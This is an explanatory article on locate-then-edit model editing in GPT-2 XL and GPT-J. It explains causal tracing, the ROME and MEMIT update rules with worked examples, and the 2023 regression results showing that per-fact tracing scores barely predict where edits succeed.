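# Model editing after causal tracing failed to predict where edits work

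## How causal tracing and the ROME editing method work

Model editing means changing a trained language model's answers about a chosen fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. For example, if a company gets a new chief executive, a developer may want the model to give the new name without paying to retrain it or disrupting its answers about other companies. In locate-then-edit methods, the researcher picks a place in the network, usually because some measurement suggests that the fact is stored there, and then changes the weights at that place.

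*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method in the family, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), along with causal tracing, which was used to choose where to edit. The paper presented the two as support for each other, because tracing pointed to a band of middle layers and edits in that band worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then compared them fact by fact and found that tracing scores are almost no help in predicting how well an edit at a given layer works. Researchers kept building locate-then-edit methods anyway. Tracing swaps activations, the numbers a network computes afresh for every prompt, while ROME changes the network's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

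### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in most of the early editing experiments, are transformers that continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: GPT-J splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 28 in GPT-J (6 billion). Every layer computes two contributions for each token and adds both to that token's vector. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

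$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of the layer that carries information between tokens. It carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "le" can draw on "Space" but not the reverse. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer (many papers say "feed-forward layer"), which processes each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector after the last layer. So when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", whatever it computed while processing the name has to reach the word "downtown" through attention.

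An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Leaving out normalisation, its output for an input $x$ is

$$m = W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{fc}}\,x)$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup. Each row of the layer's first matrix is a key that responds to a pattern in the text, and its response sets the weight of a matching value vector in the second matrix. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television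 shows.

The same experiments also gave a reason not to look for one neuron per fact. A typical input activated hundreds of these memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in terms of keys and values. ROME also uses keys and values, but it does not treat each neuron as a separate memory.

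The facts in this literature are nearly always triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the experimenter measures the probability the model gives to the object.

### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the experimenter saves every activation.

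In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and drew it ten times for each prompt. The model can still process "is in downtown" but has lost most of what identified the subject. In one GPT-J example from Hase and colleagues, where the prompt ends "is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

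The third run starts from the same noised subject, with one exception. At a chosen token and layer, the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the remaining layers compute normally. If "Seattle" comes back, the restored activation carried enough information to bring it back. The tracing effect is the size of the recovery:

$$\text{tracing effect}(t,l) = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,l}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

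Here $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noised subject, $r$ the relation, $o$ the correct object, and $v_{t,l}$ the clean activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The total effect, $p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$, is the drop in the correct object's probability from the clean run to the corrupted run, which is how much there was to recover. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects for each prompt. The experimenter can restore the whole residual stream at a point, or only the output of the MLP or attention layers.

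### What the averages showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The last token of the prompt stood out in the final layers of the grid, as expected, because the model's answer comes from there. The last token of the subject also stood out, in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, close to half of the total effect, before the model had processed any of the relation.

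Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs, which pointed to the MLP layers. Both figures come from restoring runs of ten adjacent layers, because restoring a single MLP layer's output generally had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues plotted each result at the middle of its run, so the 6.6-point peak at layer 17 is the effect of the ten layers centred there.

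They then tried to show that the recovery depended on the MLP layers. They again restored a clean residual stream state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now recovered almost nothing, which means their influence had run through the MLP layers above them. Restoring states in higher layers recovered about as much as before. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLP layers than the heat maps alone, because it tests whether the recovery needs them.

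Individual prompts varied a lot around the averages. For a single prompt, restoring some run of MLP layers at some token usually brought the probability most of the way back, to 23.6% on average. The best fixed position across all prompts reached only 15.0%. Some of that gap comes from picking a separate maximum for each prompt, but some of it probably arises because the effect peaks in different places for different facts. Meng and colleagues show several examples. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first in the name rather than the last. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" hardly mattered. In one trace with a low-confidence answer, no run of MLP layers inside the subject was decisive.

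### How far the tracing peak depends on the method

Meng and colleagues still found the early peak when they used uniform noise, matched the noise to the actual spread of the embeddings, or corrupted an extra token after the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead replaced the subject with another real one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", and reran the MLP test in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. The clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 was no longer conspicuous with swapped subjects, and was between a fifth and a half as high.

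They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, where its components stop behaving normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, one about names in a sentence, and they call it tentative. They don't call the noise results illusory. On an arithmetic task, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

Restoring several layers together also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers at once to the sum of the effects of restoring those layers one by one. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. Several layers may well produce an effect together that none produces alone. In that case the joint effect is real, but it belongs to the whole window and does not single out the layer at its centre.

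Causal tracing also can't show which activations are necessary for a behaviour, whatever noise is used. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while testing which are necessary requires copying corrupted activations into a clean run. The two tests can give very different results. So even if tracing finds a high effect at layer 17, the same information may also be available elsewhere.

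The pattern does not hold in every model family either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the early MLP peak. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled onto Qwen, restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers also had a large effect. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, holding the most prominent attention layer to its corrupted values reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. But zeroing the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers substantially reduced the model's ability to produce relevant objects. Choe and colleagues consider zeroing several layers the more reliable test for attention, because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer.

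### From tracing to a hypothesis about storage

Meng and colleagues inferred from their traces that, at the last token of the subject, each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. In their account, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the relevant part to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

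The ROME researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. They based this on an earlier study, which found that exchanging the order of transformer layers changes behaviour little. They took this to mean that the middle layers have no special division of labour. If they are right, tracing identifies a token and a band of layers, and an editor can pick any layer in the band. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect that a fact with a tracing peak at layer 14 is easier to edit at layer 14 than at layer 18.

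Up to this point all the evidence concerned activations. To test the claim about storage they needed to intervene on weights.

### ROME step by step

ROME changes only $W_{\text{proj}}$, the second matrix of one MLP layer, written $W$ from here on. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, near the centre of the MLP peak in the averaged traces.

Meng and colleagues treat the layer's weight matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The layer has to map a set of key vectors, the columns of a matrix $K$, to a set of value vectors, the columns of $V$. No matrix can do this perfectly for a large set, so they assume that training has left $W$ at the optimum that minimises the squared error of $WK \approx V$. They take a key to be the whole pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues consider each neuron separately.

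Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris requires a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that represents being in Paris.

The key $k_*$ is the input that $W$ receives at the last token of the subject. That input varies slightly with the text before the subject's name, so ROME averages it over a few dozen short random passages that the model generates, each with the name added at the end. Averaging helps modestly, raising the method's combined score on the ROME paper's benchmark from 86.1 to 89.2.

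Finding the value $v_*$ takes an optimisation. ROME substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP layer's output at the last subject token and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the new object $o^*$, "Paris", after the prompt $p$ with various random prefixes $x_j$. The second term penalizes changes in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower when its location changes. This step does not change the model's weights.

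Gradient descent searches for any output at the chosen layer that makes the rest of the network produce "Paris". It does not look for the vector that encodes the old location, Seattle, and one can run the same search at any layer.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that keeps the squared error on the old keys as small as possible while satisfying $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. The solution has a closed form:

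$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

with $C = KK^T$. The derivation is short. The original matrix satisfies the usual least-squares condition $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ changes the condition to $\hat WKK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. Requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

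Nobody knows which keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. An edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

### A two-dimensional example

As an example, suppose a memory has two-dimensional keys and values, and both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix. Before the edit, every key returns itself. The new pair is $k_* = (1,1)$ and $v_* = (3,1)$.

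The old output for this key is $(1,1)$, so the residual $v_* - Wk_*$ is $(2,0)$. The denominator is $k_*^T k_* = 2$, which gives $\Lambda = (1,0)$, and the updated matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ now returns $(3,1)$, as intended. The key $(1,-1)$ still returns $(1,-1)$ because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key $(1,0)$ now returns $(2,0)$, although the edit was not meant to change its output. The output for any key $q$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^T C^{-1} q$, so the edit also affects other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited one.

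The matrix $C$ decides where the spillover goes. Suppose the old keys lay mostly along the first axis, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit then gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ still returns $(3,1)$, but $(1,0)$ now moves only to $(1.4, 0)$. The tradeoff is that $(0,1)$ moves further, to $(1.6, 1)$ instead of $(1,1)$ in the first version. ROME pushes the disturbance into directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The real matrices have thousands of dimensions, so they can hold far more keys that barely overlap.

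### Two datasets and three scores

Researchers test such edits mainly on two datasets. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with short answers. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a rewording of the question and an unrelated fact that should not change. ROME got the inserted answer right 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. Two hypernetworks (auxiliary networks that predict weight changes) trained on zsRE itself did better on the rewordings, scoring 90.0% and 99.3%. After ROME's edits, accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24.2%, the same as before editing. This is only partly reassuring, because the unrelated facts can be about anything, and an edit mostly damages facts close to the one it changes.

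CounterFact is designed to be a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a prompt with a false answer to which the model initially gives a low probability, and the edit must make the model prefer that answer. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two rewordings of the prompt test whether the change generalises, and ten prompts about other institutions with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society, test whether the edit leaves their locations unchanged.

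The main 2022 scores count successes. An edit passes on efficacy if the new object ends up more probable than the true one, and the paraphrase prompts use the same rule. For the neighbouring subjects the true object has to stay ahead. This is a fairly lenient bar, since a new object at 3% beats an old one at 2%. Meng and colleagues also reported magnitudes, the average gap between the two probabilities. In place of those magnitudes, Hase and colleagues used measures scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that scores for different facts become easier to compare. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

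$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s,r) - p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s,r)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s,r)}$$

An edit that lifts "Glasgow" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. The paraphrase score is the same quantity for reworded prompts, averaged over the rewordings. The neighborhood score applies to a similar subject $s'$ that the edit should leave alone:

$$1 - \frac{\big|p_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s',r) - p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s',r)\big|}{0.5 + \big|p_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s',r) - 0.5\big|}$$

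The denominator is the largest possible change from the starting probability, and a score of 1 means that the probability did not change. Papers use the same names for these scores and the 2022 success counts, but figures from one cannot be converted into the other.

ROME clearly outperformed the alternatives of the time on the 2022 success counts. These are percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

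| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND (a hypernetwork) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new statement, but all except ROME tended to fail on rewordings or to change the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. ROME largely avoided both problems. It did about as well on GPT-J, with a combined score of 91.5 over 2,000 records. Fifteen volunteers compared passages generated after ROME edits with passages generated after capped fine-tuning. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the other text, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

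*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical editing method. ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, if an edit makes the Space Needle the landmark in a different city, the model still gives the same answer as before when asked for that city's landmark.

### The layer sweep and what Meng and colleagues concluded from it

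If tracing had found the right place, edits there should work better than edits elsewhere. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated ROME edits across the layers of GPT-2 XL and at different tokens within each layer. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with the best generalisation at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens failed to generalise, changed unrelated facts, or did both.

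Meng et al. concluded from the match between the edits and the traces that they understood where and how the model stores factual associations. A companion experiment seemed to support this. They edited attention weights at layer 33, where causal tracing showed a separate peak for attention, to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model repeated the new location when given the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still called it a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome.

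The inference rests on comparing two curves, edit success from the sweep and recovery from the traces, each averaged over many facts. Both could peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons. The middle layers might be a good place to write any fact, wherever that fact was stored before. To separate the two explanations, Hase and colleagues went on to compare individual facts, asking whether those with an unusually strong trace at some layer are also unusually easy to edit there.

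The 2022 experiments offer some evidence that the best layer depends on the editing method. For their fine-tuning baselines, Meng and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer on 50 CounterFact records. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the capped version, both far below the tracing peak. In GPT-J they chose layer 21 for plain fine-tuning. These choices partly reflect damage to neighbouring facts, and 50 records is a small sample, so each choice is only weak evidence on its own.

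### MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers

ROME does not scale to many edits. When ROME edited facts in GPT-J one after another, it remained effective for about 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT differs from ROME in how it writes to a layer and how many layers it writes to.

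Within a layer, MEMIT gives up ROME's demand that the new key return exactly the new value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new associations together. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the residuals (desired outputs minus current ones) as columns of $R$, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ stands for the old keys, again estimated from sample text, with a multiplier that sets how heavily the old associations count against the new. For a single edit this comes out as ROME's update scaled down. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ the identity, the key $(1,1)$ would return about $(2.33, 1)$, two thirds of the way from its old output to $(3,1)$. That compromise probably explains why ROME's edits held up slightly better under rewording when there were only a few of them.

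Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They repeated the test with severed MLP layers on GPT-J, found that the MLP layers stopped making much difference after layer 8, and chose the whole range from layer 3 to layer 8. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the edit can be divided among the six. They also cite earlier findings that edits are more robust when the weight changes are small.

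MEMIT begins at the top of the range. For each fact it finds, by gradient descent much as in ROME, a vector $z$ which would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token at layer 8. The gap between $z$ and the current state $h$ is what the six layers have to supply. Starting from the bottom, layer $l$ gets the task of adding

$$\frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}$$

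MEMIT assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3. Changing layer 3 alters the input to every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again, measures the remaining gap, and assigns a fifth of it to layer 4. It repeats this for each layer up to layer 8, which is assigned all of the remaining gap. If every layer's edit produced exactly the change the formula specifies, the layers would contribute equally.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied in sequence. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 82.0. MEMIT edited the same six layers of GPT-J for all 10,000 facts, chosen from the average trace regardless of each fact's own trace. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still studies MEMIT as its representative of the locate-then-edit family.

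## The 2023 test of tracing scores against edit success

ROME and MEMIT edit the same layers for every fact because the average trace peaks there. Traces of individual facts often peak in other layers, and Hase and colleagues used that variation to test whether a fact is easier to edit where its own trace is strong.

Hase's team had not set out to run this test. Hase told the podcast host Filan (2024), in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, that the team had reproduced the ROME results without difficulty, but noticed that tracing placed about 20% of facts in later MLP layers. Editing those facts in the later layers, and the rest in early ones, seemed like an easy improvement, but early layers gave better edits than late ones wherever tracing placed the fact.

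Earlier studies had left the question open. The team lists ten papers that checked a localization claim by changing the neurons or layers it identified and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. Such a check can show that an intervention works in the suggested place, but not that it works better there than elsewhere or that a stronger localization score goes with a better edit. Meng and colleagues did compare layers, but only on averages over many facts.

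### One tracing score and one edit score for each fact and layer

The team took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J completes correctly, since tracing can't locate a fact the model doesn't know. They had the model continue each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token, and counted the fact as known if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens. By this measure, GPT-J completed 32.6% of the prompts correctly, which left 652 facts.

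They then ran ROME on these facts at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default in this model. They number the layers from 1, so the layers that MEMIT's developers call 3 to 8 are 4 to 9 here. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score.

To score a layer, the team restored the clean outputs of five adjacent MLP layers centred on it, one token at a time, and kept the largest gain in probability from any token. They divided this gain by the total effect, which is the probability lost to the noise, so a score of 1 means full recovery. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the best restoration raises it to 0.5, the score is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5.

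The width of the window affects where a trace seems to peak. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, while one centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5 because there are no layers below. Restoring more layers produces larger effects, so a wide window favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. As the team narrowed the window, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers. The share of facts that seem to sit outside MEMIT's range therefore depends partly on the window's width. The comparison with edit success is much less sensitive to the width and gave nearly the same result with windows of five and ten layers.

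### The correlation and the regressions

At layer 6 the correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces at that layer were very slightly harder to edit there. If tracing were a guide to editing, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Hase and colleagues put little weight on the negative sign and stress that the correlation was close to zero at most layers.

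They also fitted three linear regressions to the scores from all the layers together. The first predicts an edit's rewrite score from the edit layer alone, treated as a category, so its prediction is the average score at that layer. The second uses only the tracing score. The third uses both and lets the tracing score have a different slope at each layer, so it can fit a relationship that is positive at some layers and negative at others. R² is the share of the variance in rewrite scores that a regression accounts for.

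| Predictors of ROME's rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Adding a fact's tracing score to a regression that already includes the layer explains another 0.1% of the variance in edit success. The gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) because the sample contains thousands of edits, but it is far too small to help anyone choose a layer.

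The choice of facts may be a problem. The 36-token rule admits facts whose answer has very little probability at the point where tracing measures it. For a later test, the team dropped every fact whose answer started with a probability below 0.02, which removed a quarter of the sample and left 489 of 652 facts. For the dropped facts, the fractional score divides one tiny number by another and is probably very noisy, which could hide a real correlation. But the team also repeated the layer-6 comparison with the original measures from the ROME paper, which involve no division, using the tracing effect at the last subject token, and found a correlation of −0.006. Fractional scores at the last subject token also showed no positive correlation at any layer.

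Hase told Filan that the result surprised 80 to 90% of the people the team consulted. Some of the others had never thought that language models would store information in specific places.

### How the averages can match when individual facts do not

The averages that Meng and colleagues reported can be correct even so. An invented example with three facts and two layers shows how.

| | Tracing at layer A | Edit success at A | Tracing at layer B | Edit success at B |
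|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Fact 2 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Fact 3 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.987 |

From layer A to layer B, the average tracing score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and average edit success rises from 0.91 to 0.987. A researcher who plotted only these averages could easily conclude that tracing had found the right place to edit.

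Within each layer, trace strength and edit success are negatively related. At both layers, fact 1 has the strongest trace and the worst edit, and at layer A, fact 2 has the weakest trace and the best edit. Across all six pairs, the correlation is 0.43, but all of it comes from the difference between the layers. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Fact 3's trace is stronger at A than at B, but the edit works better at B. An editor who followed each fact's own trace would edit facts 1 and 2 at B and fact 3 at A, with an average success of 0.96. Editing all three at B, regardless of the traces, would raise the average to 0.987.

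The real data show a similar pattern when the editing method is fine-tuning a single layer. Tracing alone accounts for 6.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the layer alone accounts for 75.6%. Together they account for 75.8%, so the layer number already predicts nearly everything that tracing does.

So the averages can justify using one layer for all facts, and the 2023 test was whether a fact's own trace is ever a reason to use a different one. The new result does not refute the ROME researchers' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it weakens the inference from matching curves to where facts are stored. If edits in the middle layers work because the facts are stored there, facts with stronger traces at a layer should be easier to edit at that layer, but they aren't.

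Tracing doesn't save computation either. On one graphics card, tracing the 652 facts took about twelve hours, while making the edits with one method at eight layers took about eight hours.

### Five editing problems and four methods

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. In one CounterFact record, the edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. This edit raises the probability of "Sweden" on a clean prompt, whereas tracing raises the probability of "Spain" on a prompt with a noised subject. Hase and colleagues called this standard task "error injection" and added four others, some closer to what tracing does.

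| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Raise a false answer ("Sweden") |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Raise the answer that the model gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Lower the true answer ("Spain") |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Raise the true answer further |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Raise the true answer |

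Tracing reversal does the opposite of tracing, moving the model from the true answer to the one it gives when it can't identify the subject. Amplification is possible because the model often gives a known answer a probability well below 1. Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. The editor reaches that goal by changing weights instead of restoring activations.

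The team tried each problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning limited how much any weight could change. The five-layer methods can edit exactly the layers that the tracing window restores, which addresses the concern that a one-layer edit is a poor match for a five-layer trace.

The next table gives the percentage points of variance in rewrite score that tracing adds to a regression that already includes the edit layer. (For fine-tuning one layer in tracing reversal, the paper has two inconsistent sets of figures, with gains of 0 and 0.2.)

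| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0 or 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | <0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The largest gain was 3.2 points. For comparison, the edit layer alone explained a little under 60% of the variance on average across the four new problems. Matching the number of edited layers to the tracing window made little difference.

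Tracing scores explained almost no additional variance in erasure success once layer choice was accounted for, even though removing a fact would seem to require knowing its location more than inserting a new one, which can perhaps be written anywhere. The team tested erasure only on the 489 facts with a starting probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to remove. This also excluded the facts with the least reliable fractional scores. Tracing added nothing detectable for ROME or MEMIT. For the two fine-tuning methods, it added 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, although layer choice had left 36% and 30% of the variance unexplained.

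The erasure results are similar on reworded prompts. The layer accounts for 54% of the variance with ROME and 59% with MEMIT, and tracing adds 0.1 percentage points in each case, again too little to distinguish from chance.

Hase and colleagues write that their results "appear to fully disconfirm" the idea that knowing a fact's location helps to amplify or erase it. The experiments support the narrower claim that knowing a fact's tracing score doesn't help. The null result could also arise if tracing were a poor measure of where a model stores facts. Erasure in this test means only that the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The team didn't try to recover the erased facts by other means, which is a central test in unlearning.

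### The partial exception of fact forcing

Tracing scores clearly help predict edit success only for fact forcing, and only when the editing method is fine-tuning. Even there they help only somewhat. Adding them raises the explained variance in edit success from 69.7% to 72.4% when fine-tuning changes one layer, and from 63.4% to 66.6% when it changes five, and both gains are statistically significant. The paper's plots for five-layer fine-tuning show a positive relation at many layers.

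The gain from tracing is only three points of variance, partly because the layer had already accounted for much of the total. For both methods, the gain is close to 9% of the variance the layer left unexplained. A correlation of about 0.3 within each layer would produce a gain of that size, and researchers would normally take such a relation seriously, though it is modest. It still wouldn't make tracing a good way to choose where to edit. Hase and colleagues conclude that even for fact forcing, it is better to ignore the traces and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

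They think the noised input explains the exception. Fact amplification has the same target answer as fact forcing and also raises its probability, but it uses a clean subject, and its gains are smaller. Results for the other problems also suggest that neither the choice of target nor the direction of the change makes much difference. This argument by elimination is reasonable, but the noise can't be the full explanation, because tracing added only 0.3 points for ROME on the same noised inputs. The relation also disappears on reworded prompts, where tracing adds 0.2 points for both fine-tuning methods, no more than chance might produce.

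### Did ROME succeed too often for the test to work?

One weakness of the main regression is that nearly all the edits succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer the team tested except the last. With almost no variation in edit success to predict, an accurate map of where GPT-J stores its facts might also have scored close to zero.

The 94.7% for layer choice is also less informative than it looks, because it mostly reflects the difference between the last layer, layer 28, and the other eight layers in the regression. The prediction errors in the paper's appendix imply a total variance in rewrite scores of about 0.10, of which layer choice accounts for about 0.095. If ROME averaged 0.98 at the other eight layers and zero at layer 28, that gap alone would produce a variance of 0.095. ROME must therefore have scored close to zero at layer 28.

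That failure is expected, because no attention remains after the final layer to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

Layer choice therefore leaves 5.3% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for about 2% of that remainder, or 0.1 percentage points. This is a fairer figure than 0.1% of the total, but tracing still does badly. However, most of the remainder may be small differences between edits that all worked, which are of little interest. A convincing test needs a measure on which some edits succeed and others fail within the same layer.

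### What the appendices add

The additional experiments provide several such measures. The table gives percentages of variance for error injection.

| Model, method and score | Layer alone | Unexplained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, rewrite | 94.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer, rewrite | 75.6 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning five layers, rewrite | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
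| GPT-J, MEMIT, rewrite | 67.7 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, rewrite | 69.8 | 30.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, rewrite | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, paraphrase | 27.9 | 72.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, paraphrase | 24.6 | 75.4 | 2.3 |

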